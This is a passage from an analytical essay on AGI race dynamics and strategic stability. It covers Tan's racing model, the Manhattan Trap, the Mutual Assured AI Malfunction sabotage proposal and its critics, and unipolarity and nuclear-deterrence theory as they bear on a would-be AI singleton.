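D is missing from this threshold because, as the previous section noted, both states suffer the catastrophe whichever of them causes it. But deploying leaves a state better off than if nobody deployed only when V exceeds

[I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If I is 10, π is 0.5, D is 1,000 and the loser gets nothing, the first threshold is 20 and the second is 1,020. For any value in between, each state hurries to deploy a system even though it expects to end up worse off. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 2,020 but leaves the first at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without slowing deployment.

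A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. Tan calls this the saviour premium, and it equals D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of deploying safely. In the example, a difference of one percentage point is worth 10, which is the whole cost of deployment. The state would therefore be willing to deploy an AGI of no value to itself just to stop its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one.

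These results depend heavily on Tan's assumption that a state with AGI under its control will dominate the other in every domain, so that S is close to zero and the loser has no credible second strike. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a state that waits survives. Whether AGI would eliminate the loser's second strike is disputed. Goldstein and Salib think this is far from obvious, partly because nuclear weapons are a primitive technology that nobody can hack directly.

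Under Tan's own formula, the result depends heavily on this premise. The first threshold would rise from 20 to 33 if the loser kept a fifth of the value, and to 100 if it kept two fifths. With an equal division, the pressure to be first would disappear. Tan therefore proposes a treaty to share the winnings. An arsenal that survived the race might also reduce the pressure somewhat, even without a treaty. It would let the loser keep its territory and government, which are probably what it most fears losing, though it would not earn the loser a share of AGI's profits.

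The model also leaves out attack. Each state can deploy or wait but cannot damage the other's project, so the model accounts for racing but not fighting. Better information has mixed effects in the model. A state that can see that its rival is years away from AGI can take its time, but one that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. Tan contrasts these results with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all and restraint can be stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Fear of a common disaster thus seems more likely to prevent a race than to stop one that has begun.

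### Why a race might invite war

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind most calls for the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Such an advantage would have to include the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to see the project as a threat to its existence and to attack it before it was finished.

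The racing state could avoid this danger in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each. Its rivals might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, but this would be difficult when outsiders can monitor energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements, and the Soviet Union obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. Or its rivals might hold off because they thought they could win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Rivals may also keep up with the leader by stealing its work, and they have more reason to attack if they can't.

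Katzke and Futerman recognise that a nuclear war with the United States would be as bad for the rival as the domination it feared. They therefore expect a limited attack, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear ones, by a government that believes it can prevent escalation. In the earlier example, the rival would be looking for an attack in which it loses 0.1 instead of 0.5. Such an attack may not exist, but the rival only has to believe that it does. They suggest that having a non-nuclear option could make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

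They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in nine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, but reject, the opposing view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In that version, mutual restraint is worth 3 and racing alone is worth 4, and a state does better by racing whatever the other does.

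The disagreement is mainly about the value of winning alone. A leader that expected its rivals' arsenals to survive would have reason to value winning alone less, since it still could not govern those rivals. Nuclear deterrence can therefore reduce both the incentive to race and the winner's power afterwards. But if the leader expected to overcome those arsenals, winning alone would be worth more to it and would frighten its rivals more.

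### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Early in 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival's AI project that looked likely to give its owner an insurmountable lead. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from starting such projects. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they want governments to make it more orderly through agreed warnings, inspections and limits.

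*Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the threatened response as a series of steps. The attacker would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally wider hostilities that threaten other assets. Escalating gradually gives the leader several chances to stop and lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures are enough.

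The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argued that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A recursion could also leave nobody in control of the resulting systems, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

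The argument that sabotage would work is that AI development is exposed to attack. The most advanced systems require billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and think that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could correct these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort away from the race.

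Under MAIM, a state mainly threatens to make a rival's AI project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This differs from mutually assured destruction, in which a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens. MAIM's supporters hope only that it will hold for some years while states arrange a more stable regime.

### Red lines and visibility

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make MAD effective and checked MAIM for each. They found four missing: an unmistakable red line, clear warning that someone is crossing it, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They were unsure about the other three: whether the ability to respond would survive an attack, whether the response would work, and whether states could keep control of the technology.

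Hendrycks and Khoja replied that several of these features matter only for retaliation. A state that sabotages a project before it is complete does not need to survive an attack first, and the risk of sabotage can discourage the leader even if it never learns who was responsible. These are good answers on attribution and survival, but they do not settle the questions about red lines and visibility, which matter more when a state has to act in advance.

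Progress in AI is gradual, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the leader could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a permitted activity, such as AI systems writing software on their own, may be close to a forbidden one, such as AI systems doing all of a laboratory's research. Even developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can improve considerably after training.

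Hendrycks and Khoja think the line is clear enough to be useful. They say that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis gives weight to the possibility that it would take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can deter even if its limits are vague. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no state appears eager to test that threshold. IAPS makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory, since nobody has specified exactly what would get them shot down.

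Vague threats probably work best when both sides already regard the conduct they are meant to deter as hostile. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently treat training an AI system as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the danger, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes might have to change quickly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggested that the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. If they are right, the leader is already approaching the proposed red line in small steps.

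Rivals also have to be able to observe what the leader is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. Abecassis points out that the plan to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state needs to know when someone has crossed the line to threaten sensibly, and it needs the inspections to know that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

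Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI development and need little reason to do more. Poor security makes both spying and theft easier, and a rival that could copy the leader's models might not need to sabotage anything. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that theft should count as a form of MAIM because it narrows the gap with the leader. But theft would help China more than Russia, since a stolen model is of limited use to a state without the computing power to run it at scale.

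### Delaying a project and stopping it

Sabotage is also less certain to work than a nuclear strike on a city. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the leader could rebuild a damaged data centre, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or protect its existing sites. MIRI compares such attacks with the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the policy exercises that Abecassis had seen, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. He acknowledged that the sample was small, and the results of an exercise also depend on its designers' assumptions about what sabotage can do.

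Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hardening and dispersal are expensive, and that a state which insisted on them while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They argue that sabotage could be useful even if it didn't prevent superintelligence, because it could slow the leader down, make the riskiest methods less attractive and show that worse might follow.

This may be right about usefulness, but it concedes part of the case for deterrence. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that even a credible threat might not deter a state, because giving up its AI programme would leave it essentially as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader, the project costs 10, and failure brings no further penalty. Trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 90 per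 cent chance of stopping the project. A delay of a year or two would barely change this calculation, unless the leader's rivals could catch up in that time.

The rival can strengthen the threat by adding a punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks MAIM would need such punishment to outweigh the attraction of world dominance, but warns that it would be much more likely to escalate. He would prefer to draw the red lines earlier, around the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, where rivals could observe more and would have more time to act. Earlier red lines would mean losing, or at least postponing, many of the benefits of advanced AI.

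### Escalation

An attack on data centres inside the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power's homeland. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they argue that China might consider American dominance a smaller risk than nuclear war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three RAND critics, rejects the basic threat as not credible. It argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war.

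This objection is strongest against physical attacks. States already conduct cyberattacks on one another, and a rival could tolerate some risk of escalation if the stakes were high enough. For example, if a rival would lose 30 by falling behind and 100 in a war, and sabotage had an even chance of keeping it from falling behind, it could rationally accept up to a 15 per cent risk of war. The less effective the sabotage, the smaller the risk worth taking. A rival could therefore find that the measures mild enough to be safe achieve little, and that those severe enough that they might work are too dangerous to use.

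The two sides may also disagree about who is the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues described the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the description fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. In Schelling's account, threats are easiest to believe when a state is defending what it already has. The leader would be defending facilities on its own soil and the rival would be defending its independence, so each could expect the other to yield. In Powell's model, the danger in a crisis comes from this sort of uncertainty.

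Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They expect escalation to be unavoidable if rational states do not cooperate. A state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. Organised deterrence could well be safer than improvised sabotage, but it might still fail. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States protects its AI projects, conceals their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without clear rules. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand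 whatever AI-enabled capabilities an adversary develops. A rival confident that it could withstand the leader's advances would have less reason to attack.

### How likely an attack is

The risk of a preventive attack depends heavily on what governments believe about AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) distinguish two motives for attacking, securing AGI's advantages for oneself and denying them to a rival. Either motive is strong only if leaders expect AGI to transform the balance of power. In the example at the start of this section, a rival that expected its chance of winning to fall only from 0.4 to 0.3 could get up to 0.46 from peace, and would have no reason to fight even if war cost just 0.1. Persuading governments that superintelligence is important might therefore make an attack more likely, even if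 it also made them more careful with their own systems.

Oscar Delaney, Wildeford's co-author, later estimated the probabilities in a list of considerations that he compiled for IAPS in December 2025. He took the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and broke the forecast into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's probability | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Even superintelligence may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
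| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% | It may think China is bluffing, or continue in protected sites |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent for the full sequence. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China succeeds in delaying American AI and the United States refuses to back down, which could mean war or a slower race under constant attack. In the remaining 58 per cent, China either does not expect to lose its power or does not cause a serious delay. These are one researcher's judgements, and they are not entirely independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. They still show how a forecast can be improbable overall even when each step is plausible.

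The first doubt in the table affects a rival's incentive to sabotage the leader. If China trusted its arsenal to survive superintelligence, it would have less need to sabotage the American project beforehand. The leader might therefore face the most determined sabotage when it had the best prospect of escaping nuclear deterrence.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. The first reason may be weakening. They quote President Trump's claim that whoever wins at AI wins, though a leader can want to win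 a commercial and technological race without being willing to go to war over it.

War remains possible. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. AI capability is also harder to measure than numbers of missiles or aircraft, so the two sides could disagree about which was ahead. Either might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had penetrated its computers, and both might then expect to win. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could turn into a war over AI even if nobody had planned a preventive attack.

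Sabotage seems more likely than preventive war to obstruct a would-be singleton, and more likely to delay the attempt than to end it. IAPS thinks Russia may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI, but for the same reason Russia would probably gain less from a delay.

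## Theories of a single superpower among nuclear-armed states

The models described so far mostly set one state against another. International relations theorists have studied the broader question of how all the other states would respond to one far stronger than any of them. They have had a real case to examine since 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower. They call such a system unipolar, and they disagree about how long it can last and whether nuclear weapons help preserve it.

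### Balancing against the strongest state

Balance-of-power theory predicts that a unipolar system will not last long. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known proponent, argued that a state that wants to survive must protect itself because no higher authority will. Weaker states cannot be sure how a much stronger state will use its power, so they build up their own forces (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing) until the strongest state no longer dominates.

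In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a published debate about unipolarity, the political scientist Christopher Layne argued that earlier bids for dominance failed because other states allied against the rulers who made them and because those rulers overextended themselves. His examples were the Habsburgs Charles V and Philip II, followed by Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

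In 1993 Waltz and Layne each predicted that new great powers would soon rise to balance the United States. Waltz expected Germany and Japan to be among them. This did not happen, and in 1999 William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that the reason was the American lead, which was so large that no state could challenge it for decades. He and Stephen Brooks later developed this idea into the theory of power preponderance.

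A simple example shows why the size of the lead might matter so much. Suppose the leader has 100 units of military power and each of four rivals has 30. Together the rivals would have 120, enough to outmatch the leader, but any three would have only 90, so all four would have to join. Each would also be tempted to let the others take the risk. If each rival had only 20 units, all four together would have just 80, so they would have little reason to form an alliance.

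Geography also makes it harder to challenge the United States. The international relations scholar Campbell Craig explained in an interview with E-IR that the potential challengers are all in the Eastern hemisphere. A state there that armed itself against the United States would alarm its neighbours and might start a regional arms race that it would rather avoid.

Preponderance theory shares much of Waltz's reasoning, including the premise that states would like to balance a dominant power, but holds that they won't try when the attempt looks hopeless. Under this theory, the leader is safe only while its lead stays very large.

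### What nuclear weapons add to the explanation

This reasoning does not depend on nuclear weapons. In *Unipolarity and Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the political theorist Daniel Deudney observed that nearly all writers on unipolarity mentioned nuclear weapons, but almost no analysts of nuclear weapons had considered unipolarity, and he called the relation between the two a puzzle. Theorists largely agree that nuclear weapons deter conflict by making war far more destructive, but they still dispute what deterrence requires and how easily it can fail.

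Whether rivals can resist a dominant power depends heavily on how large an arsenal they need to deter it. If a few warheads that would survive a first strike are enough, even a poor country can protect itself. If deterrence requires a large and constantly modernised arsenal, only the richest rivals can resist, and perhaps not forever.

According to the theory of the "nuclear revolution", most closely associated with Robert Jervis, thermonuclear bombs and intercontinental missiles make major war insane and should therefore push great powers towards stability and compromise. Waltz largely agreed about these effects, yet he also expected nuclear-armed states to balance the United States. In *American Power Preponderance and the Nuclear Revolution* (Craig, 2009), Craig argues that Waltz's view of nuclear weapons undercuts his prediction of balancing, because a state with a secure arsenal has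 much less need to match the leader's army and navy and has good reason to fear a rivalry that could end in nuclear war.

Craig presented this as an improvement to preponderance theory, but it is also a rival explanation, because the two imply different behavior if the leader's advantage shrinks. Rivals that hold back because the gap is too wide should start balancing as it closes, while those that hold back because they are already safe, or because they fear nuclear war, might not. Nuclear weapons also remove the problem of assembling an alliance. The four rivals in the example have to combine their armies to stop the leader, but with nuclear weapons each could deter an invasion alone.

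John Glenn objected in *The Flawed Logic of a MAD Man* (Glenn, 2011) that Craig had reduced security to territorial security. States also have secondary interests, such as influence over their neighbours, and Glenn argued that they still use conventional forces to balance one another over these. He expected a balance of power to return eventually but thought that no country or coalition was yet strong enough to create one. Craig replied in the same journal with *Rebuttal of John Glenn's 'The Flawed Logic of a MAD Man'* (2011), and he still puts great weight on the protection a nuclear arsenal gives. He told E-IR that no state since 1945 has attacked a nuclear-armed one with the aim of threatening its survival.

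Glenn's distinction fits Powell's model well. Since nuclear threats do little to protect a distant client state, a rival that wants influence abroad still has a reason to buy ships and aircraft. But this motive is weaker than the fear of conquest in Waltz's theory, which forces a state to balance at almost any cost. A state that wants more influence can decide that the ships and aircraft are too expensive.

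### Monteiro's theory of durable unipolarity

*Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro, 2014) is the most detailed attempt to combine the study of unipolarity and nuclear weapons. Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, thought that scholars predicting American decline and those predicting lasting American dominance were both partly right. He argued that whether unipolarity lasts depends on how destructive a war would be and on what the dominant state does.

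Monteiro sorted states into three groups. A great power could plausibly avoid defeat in an all-out defensive war against the strongest state, and can sustain military operations far from home on a similar scale to that state. A major power can defend itself but cannot operate on that scale abroad. A minor power can do neither. In practice, he counted every nuclear-armed state other than the United States as a major power. This groups North Korea with China, and Japan with the tiny island state of Nauru, but it separates the states that can deter the strongest state from those that cannot.

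The argument then runs as follows.

1. States want above all to survive, and they also want wealth, partly because a state that stops growing may not remain secure.
2. Without nuclear weapons, a state can best protect itself by matching the leader's forces, so unipolarity soon ends.
3. With nuclear weapons, a state can protect itself without matching those forces. The leader's conventional superiority no longer threatens its survival.
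4. A nuclear arsenal does not protect a state's economic growth in the same way. If the leader tries to hold back that growth, or to change the military situation in the state's region, the state has reason to build more conventional forces.
5. Unipolarity can therefore last if rivals have secure arsenals and the leader leaves them room to grow.

The leader has to choose both a military strategy and an economic one. Monteiro called the combination that preserves its position "defensive accommodation".

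| What the leader does | What nuclear-armed major powers do | Effect on unipolarity |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds the status quo in their regions and accommodates their growth | Keep a deterrent and feel little need for global forces | It can last |
| Tries to contain their economic growth | Build up conventional forces | It erodes |
| Changes the status quo in their regions in its own favour | Build up conventional forces | It erodes |
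| Withdraws from their regions | Compete with one another and arm | It erodes |

Monteiro's main evidence was China. By 2015 its economy was larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy had ever been, but it had not tried to match America's ability to fight anywhere in the world. Monteiro attributed this to American policy, which had accommodated Chinese growth and upheld the status quo in East Asia. Michael Beckley, another participant in the roundtable, was less convinced. He noted that China had increased its defence budget by 170 per cent in a decade, and argued that Chinese leaders wanted to change several features of the status quo, including Taiwan's position. Monteiro replied that a regional build-up would not end unipolarity as he defined it, even if it eventually drove the United States out of East Asia.

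That reply saves the theory but makes it less useful. A leader that could no longer intervene near its strongest rival would be much less dominant, even if theorists still called the system unipolar. Later events are also hard to interpret. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, and China has continued to enlarge its navy and nuclear arsenal. Monteiro's theory would predict a build-up after such restrictions, but Layne's would predict one with or without them, and China's build-up began before the restrictions.

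In the same debate, Jeffrey Taliaferro argued that the theory does not adequately explain why a leading state changes strategy. After 2001, for example, the United States went from upholding the status quo in the Middle East to overturning it. Monteiro answered that the September 11 attacks had raised the expected costs of the old strategy, but he accepted that it would be useful to add domestic politics and ideology to the theory. He concluded that "unparalleled military power requires unequalled self-restraint". If unipolarity depends on the leading state's restraint, it has to survive every change of government and every shock that makes restraint less popular.

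Monteiro's conditions are a particular problem for a leader that hopes to become a singleton by stopping others from catching up. In his theory, trying to hold back a nuclear-armed rival's growth is one of the surest ways to make that rival arm further. The policy that best preserves the leader's military superiority could even let another country's economy overtake its own, as Monteiro acknowledged.

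### War with states that have no deterrent

*Unrest Assured*, an earlier article (Monteiro, 2011), argues that a unipolar world would not be peaceful because the leader would often fight minor powers that refused to accept its wishes. When there are two or more great powers, a weak state threatened by one may find protection from another, but under unipolarity it has nobody to turn to. After American-led forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained that this would not have happened if the Soviets had still been Iraq's patron.

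Without a protector, a weak state has more reason to want a nuclear weapon, because it has no other way to deter the leader. War is also less risky for the leader, because no other great power is likely to join in. The weak state cannot convincingly promise never to build a bomb, and the leader cannot convincingly promise never to attack. This is the commitment problem again, except that here the stronger state has a motive to attack before its position gets worse.

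Monteiro supported the argument with figures for the share of years that great powers had spent at war:

| Period | Type of system | Share of great-power years at war |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several great powers | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two great powers | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One great power | 59% |

The last figure represents 13 of 22 years, all from one country. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review*, called it a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Without those two wars, the United States would have been at war in two of the 22 years, or about 9 per cent. Wohlforth pointed out that by most other measures, including a person's chance of dying in organised violence, the period was the most peaceful since the modern state system formed. He accepted that Monteiro had found real gaps in his own theory, which barely covered conflict between strong and weak states. The statistics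 are therefore poor evidence that unipolarity causes war in general, but they are consistent with the narrower claim that a dominant state often uses force against countries that cannot deter it.

The nuclear part of the argument is also open to question. Beckley observed that no country had begun a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that weak states had wanted the bomb during the Cold War too. He added that a leading state without a great-power competitor has less reason to care what minor powers do. Monteiro answered that the states most at odds with the United States already had programmes when the Cold War ended, and that only North Korea's had succeeded. American threats or attacks could have discouraged other countries from starting, so the absence of new programmes does not show that demand for the weapons disappeared.

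A would-be singleton should find it much easier to prevent new arsenals than to remove old ones. Craig told E-IR that even a small arsenal can deter American coercion and attack, and that this explains why the United States has been so interested in non-proliferation. A country that gets the bomb may be able to resist the dominant power for as long as its weapons can survive.

### Why competition continues

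Layne disputed the basic premise of Monteiro's theory, that a secure arsenal makes a state feel safe enough to stop competing. He argued that survival is mainly a means to other ends, such as wealth and status. Before 1914 neither Britain nor Germany threatened the other's survival, yet Germany built an expensive battle fleet because it wanted recognition as Britain's equal. The United States and the Soviet Union kept up an intense conventional arms race long after each could destroy the other. Russia opposed NATO's expansion towards its borders even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

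Monteiro replied that the German example came from before the nuclear age and that his theory predicted the Russian response, since NATO's expansion changed the status quo in Russia's region. Layne also thought the theory contradicted itself. If fear of nuclear war deters rivals from challenging a restrained leading state, it should deter them just as much from challenging an aggressive one, because the war would be equally terrible. Monteiro answered that a state whose survival is already in danger will accept risks that a secure state would not.

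Much of this disagreement comes from treating an arms build-up as if it were nearly as dangerous as a war. Building aircraft carriers does not normally start a nuclear war, and a nuclear-armed state can build them with less fear that the leader will attack first. Nuclear arsenals protect both the leader as it pulls ahead and a rival as it catches up. They therefore reduce a rival's need to balance but also make balancing safer. Beckley similarly argued that if nuclear deterrence is as solid as Monteiro believed, a rival may also feel safer using conventional force in short, limited wars.

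Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the broadest case against the theory of the nuclear revolution in their 2020 book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. They try to explain why nuclear-armed states still seek allies, territory and military advantage when the theory implies that they could relax. They argue that governments have good reasons not to trust a nuclear stalemate. A state may be unsure how much retaliation it needs to deter a determined enemy, or may worry that new technology will make its weapons vulnerable. It also has to plan for a conventional war in which the losing side might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

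Avey (2023) groups their book with others published since 2020 by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin and Brendan Green, all of which challenge central parts of the theory. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* examines American strategy late in the Cold War, when the United States sought nuclear superiority instead of settling for mutual vulnerability. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), the political scientist Vipin Narang called Green's book the best on that strategy in thirty years.

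This evidence counts strongly against the prediction that nuclear-armed states will stop competing, but less strongly against the claim that they can deter invasion. A government might spend heavily on its forces out of caution, or because it wants influence as well as safety. The superpowers competed for four decades without fighting each other directly on a large scale.

If rivals never feel fully secure, as Lieber and Press's argument implies, they will keep trying to weaken the leader, and unipolarity will be less durable than Monteiro hoped. But if the rivals are right to feel insecure, a leader with good enough technology might one day be able to disarm them.

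### Supremacy without control

Even if unipolarity can last, as Monteiro argues, it is not a singleton. He describes unipolarity as a form of anarchy, meaning that no government stands above the states. The leading state's power is incomplete, and other states can pursue their own policies on issues they care about more than it does. If the leading state could control every other state's external behaviour, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and his theory would no longer apply. An empire goes further by denying other states legal equality.

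Bostrom's definition of a singleton is stricter than Monteiro's definition of hegemony. A superpower that cannot stop eight other countries from keeping nuclear weapons cannot prevent every threat to its supremacy, and it does not control taxation or territory within their borders. In Monteiro's unipolar world, the leader can fight almost anywhere, but several states can deter an attack on themselves. This is the same as the weakly multipolar order described in the first section.

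Layne would not call this system unipolar, because he defines a great power by its ability to defend itself, and by that definition China already qualifies. Monteiro thought definitions could only be more or less useful, and preferred one that distinguished states that can intervene on the other side of the world from those that cannot. Both descriptions can be true. The United States could invade Iraq in 2003 without worrying much about a Chinese military response, but invading China would have been far more dangerous.

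Rivals' nuclear weapons therefore both help the leader keep its position and limit its control. A nuclear-armed rival can be safe without overthrowing the leader, so it may tolerate the leader's supremacy for a long time. But it can do so only because the leader cannot conquer it. If the leader found a way to neutralise the rival's arsenal, it would gain the control it had lacked, but it would also remove the rival's main reason for accepting its supremacy. Unipolarity might be quite stable when the leader's dominance is moderate and become unstable as the leader approaches complete control.

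Superiority may not bring much control even over states without nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press argued in an article that the United States was gaining nuclear primacy. Jeffrey Lantis pointed out in a letter replying to the article that the country already had primacy in the vast majority of its relations with other countries, and that recent events suggested this had not given it coercive leverage. Monteiro likewise wrote that preponderant military power does not necessarily get states what they want.

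A dominant state may also be able to weaken a nuclear-armed rival without attacking it. In an undergraduate honours thesis, *Second-Strike Nuclear Forces and Neorealist Theory*, Lombard argued that nuclear weapons protect a state from military threats but nothing protects it as well from economic ones. Lombard concluded that nuclear-armed states should balance the leader's economic power instead of its armies. Layne doubted that even a dominant state could endanger a major power's survival through economic pressure, because it would have to hold a coalition together for a long time. A rival would be more vulnerable if it depended on the leader for something it could not buy elsewhere.

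### The argument that nuclear danger requires a world state

Some theorists conclude almost the opposite, that humanity needs a world government because independent nuclear-armed states will eventually fight a catastrophic war. Craig's 2009 article criticised Brooks and Wohlforth on these grounds for recommending indefinite American preponderance. A benevolent superpower might be preferable to a hostile one, but other countries would still have the means to destroy it.

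The argument depends on how long deterrence has to work. If, for illustration, the risk of nuclear war were half a per cent a year, the chance of at least one war would be about 5 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over two centuries. Waltz took a much more favourable view and welcomed the fear of nuclear war as a force for peace. Craig (2025) argues in *The Normative Problem of Nuclear War in the Thought of Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer* that Waltz and Mearsheimer both broke their own rule against advocating policies when they wrote about nuclear war, and that this threatens the logic of their theories.

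In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), Craig makes the case for what he calls a Weberian world state, after the sociologist Max Weber. Its members would accept its monopoly on the weapons needed to wage war. The state would take all existing nuclear weapons and prevent anyone from building more. Craig argues that a world government without this monopoly could not enforce its laws. If Russia kept its arsenal and invaded the Baltic states, for example, the government would have to accept the invasion or go to war. This is similar to the objection to a singleton, but it applies to a government that most of the world might have accepted.

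Deudney agrees that the present system of states is incompatible with nuclear weapons but rejects a centralised world state. He points out that governments have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, and that nobody could escape a world government that became tyrannical. He also thinks such a state is unnecessary, because national governments became powerful and centralised partly to deal with foreign enemies, and a world government would have none. He instead proposes "negarchy", a system of mutual restraint in which states would bind one another through strong arms control institutions with divided powers, with no central authority above them.

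Craig mainly objects that Russia and China would see these institutions as American rule and refuse to join. Deudney wants the institutions to be liberal, and the United States is the only liberal state strong enough to establish them. If the liberal states went ahead alone, they would still face nuclear-armed opponents and would have to keep their own weapons and military hierarchies. Craig also argues that even an impartial system would need intrusive powers, because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide.

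He supports this with the failure of atomic control in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan, proposed that the United States gradually transfer its atomic materials and knowledge to an international agency. President Truman and his advisers feared that the Soviet Union would secretly build a bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch then presented a stricter version, under which no country could veto action against a violator and the United States would give up nothing until inspections were complete. Stalin had no intention of opening his territory to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough.

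They would worry more if there were more nuclear states. If each of nine states had an independent 1 per cent chance of successfully hiding some weapons, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 9 per cent. A state that succeeded could have the only nuclear arsenal on Earth. Craig concludes that states will not disarm unless a world government can guarantee that all the others have disarmed, and that they will not accept such a government if one state dominates it.

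According to Craig, the United States could get around this obstacle by combining offensive weapons with missile defences until it could overcome the Russian and Chinese deterrents, and then inviting both countries to join its order or face defeat. He calls this the most logical strategy for achieving an American-led world order but warns that it carries tremendous risks of nuclear war. He prefers a compromise among the great powers, made before a war because few people might survive to make one afterwards.

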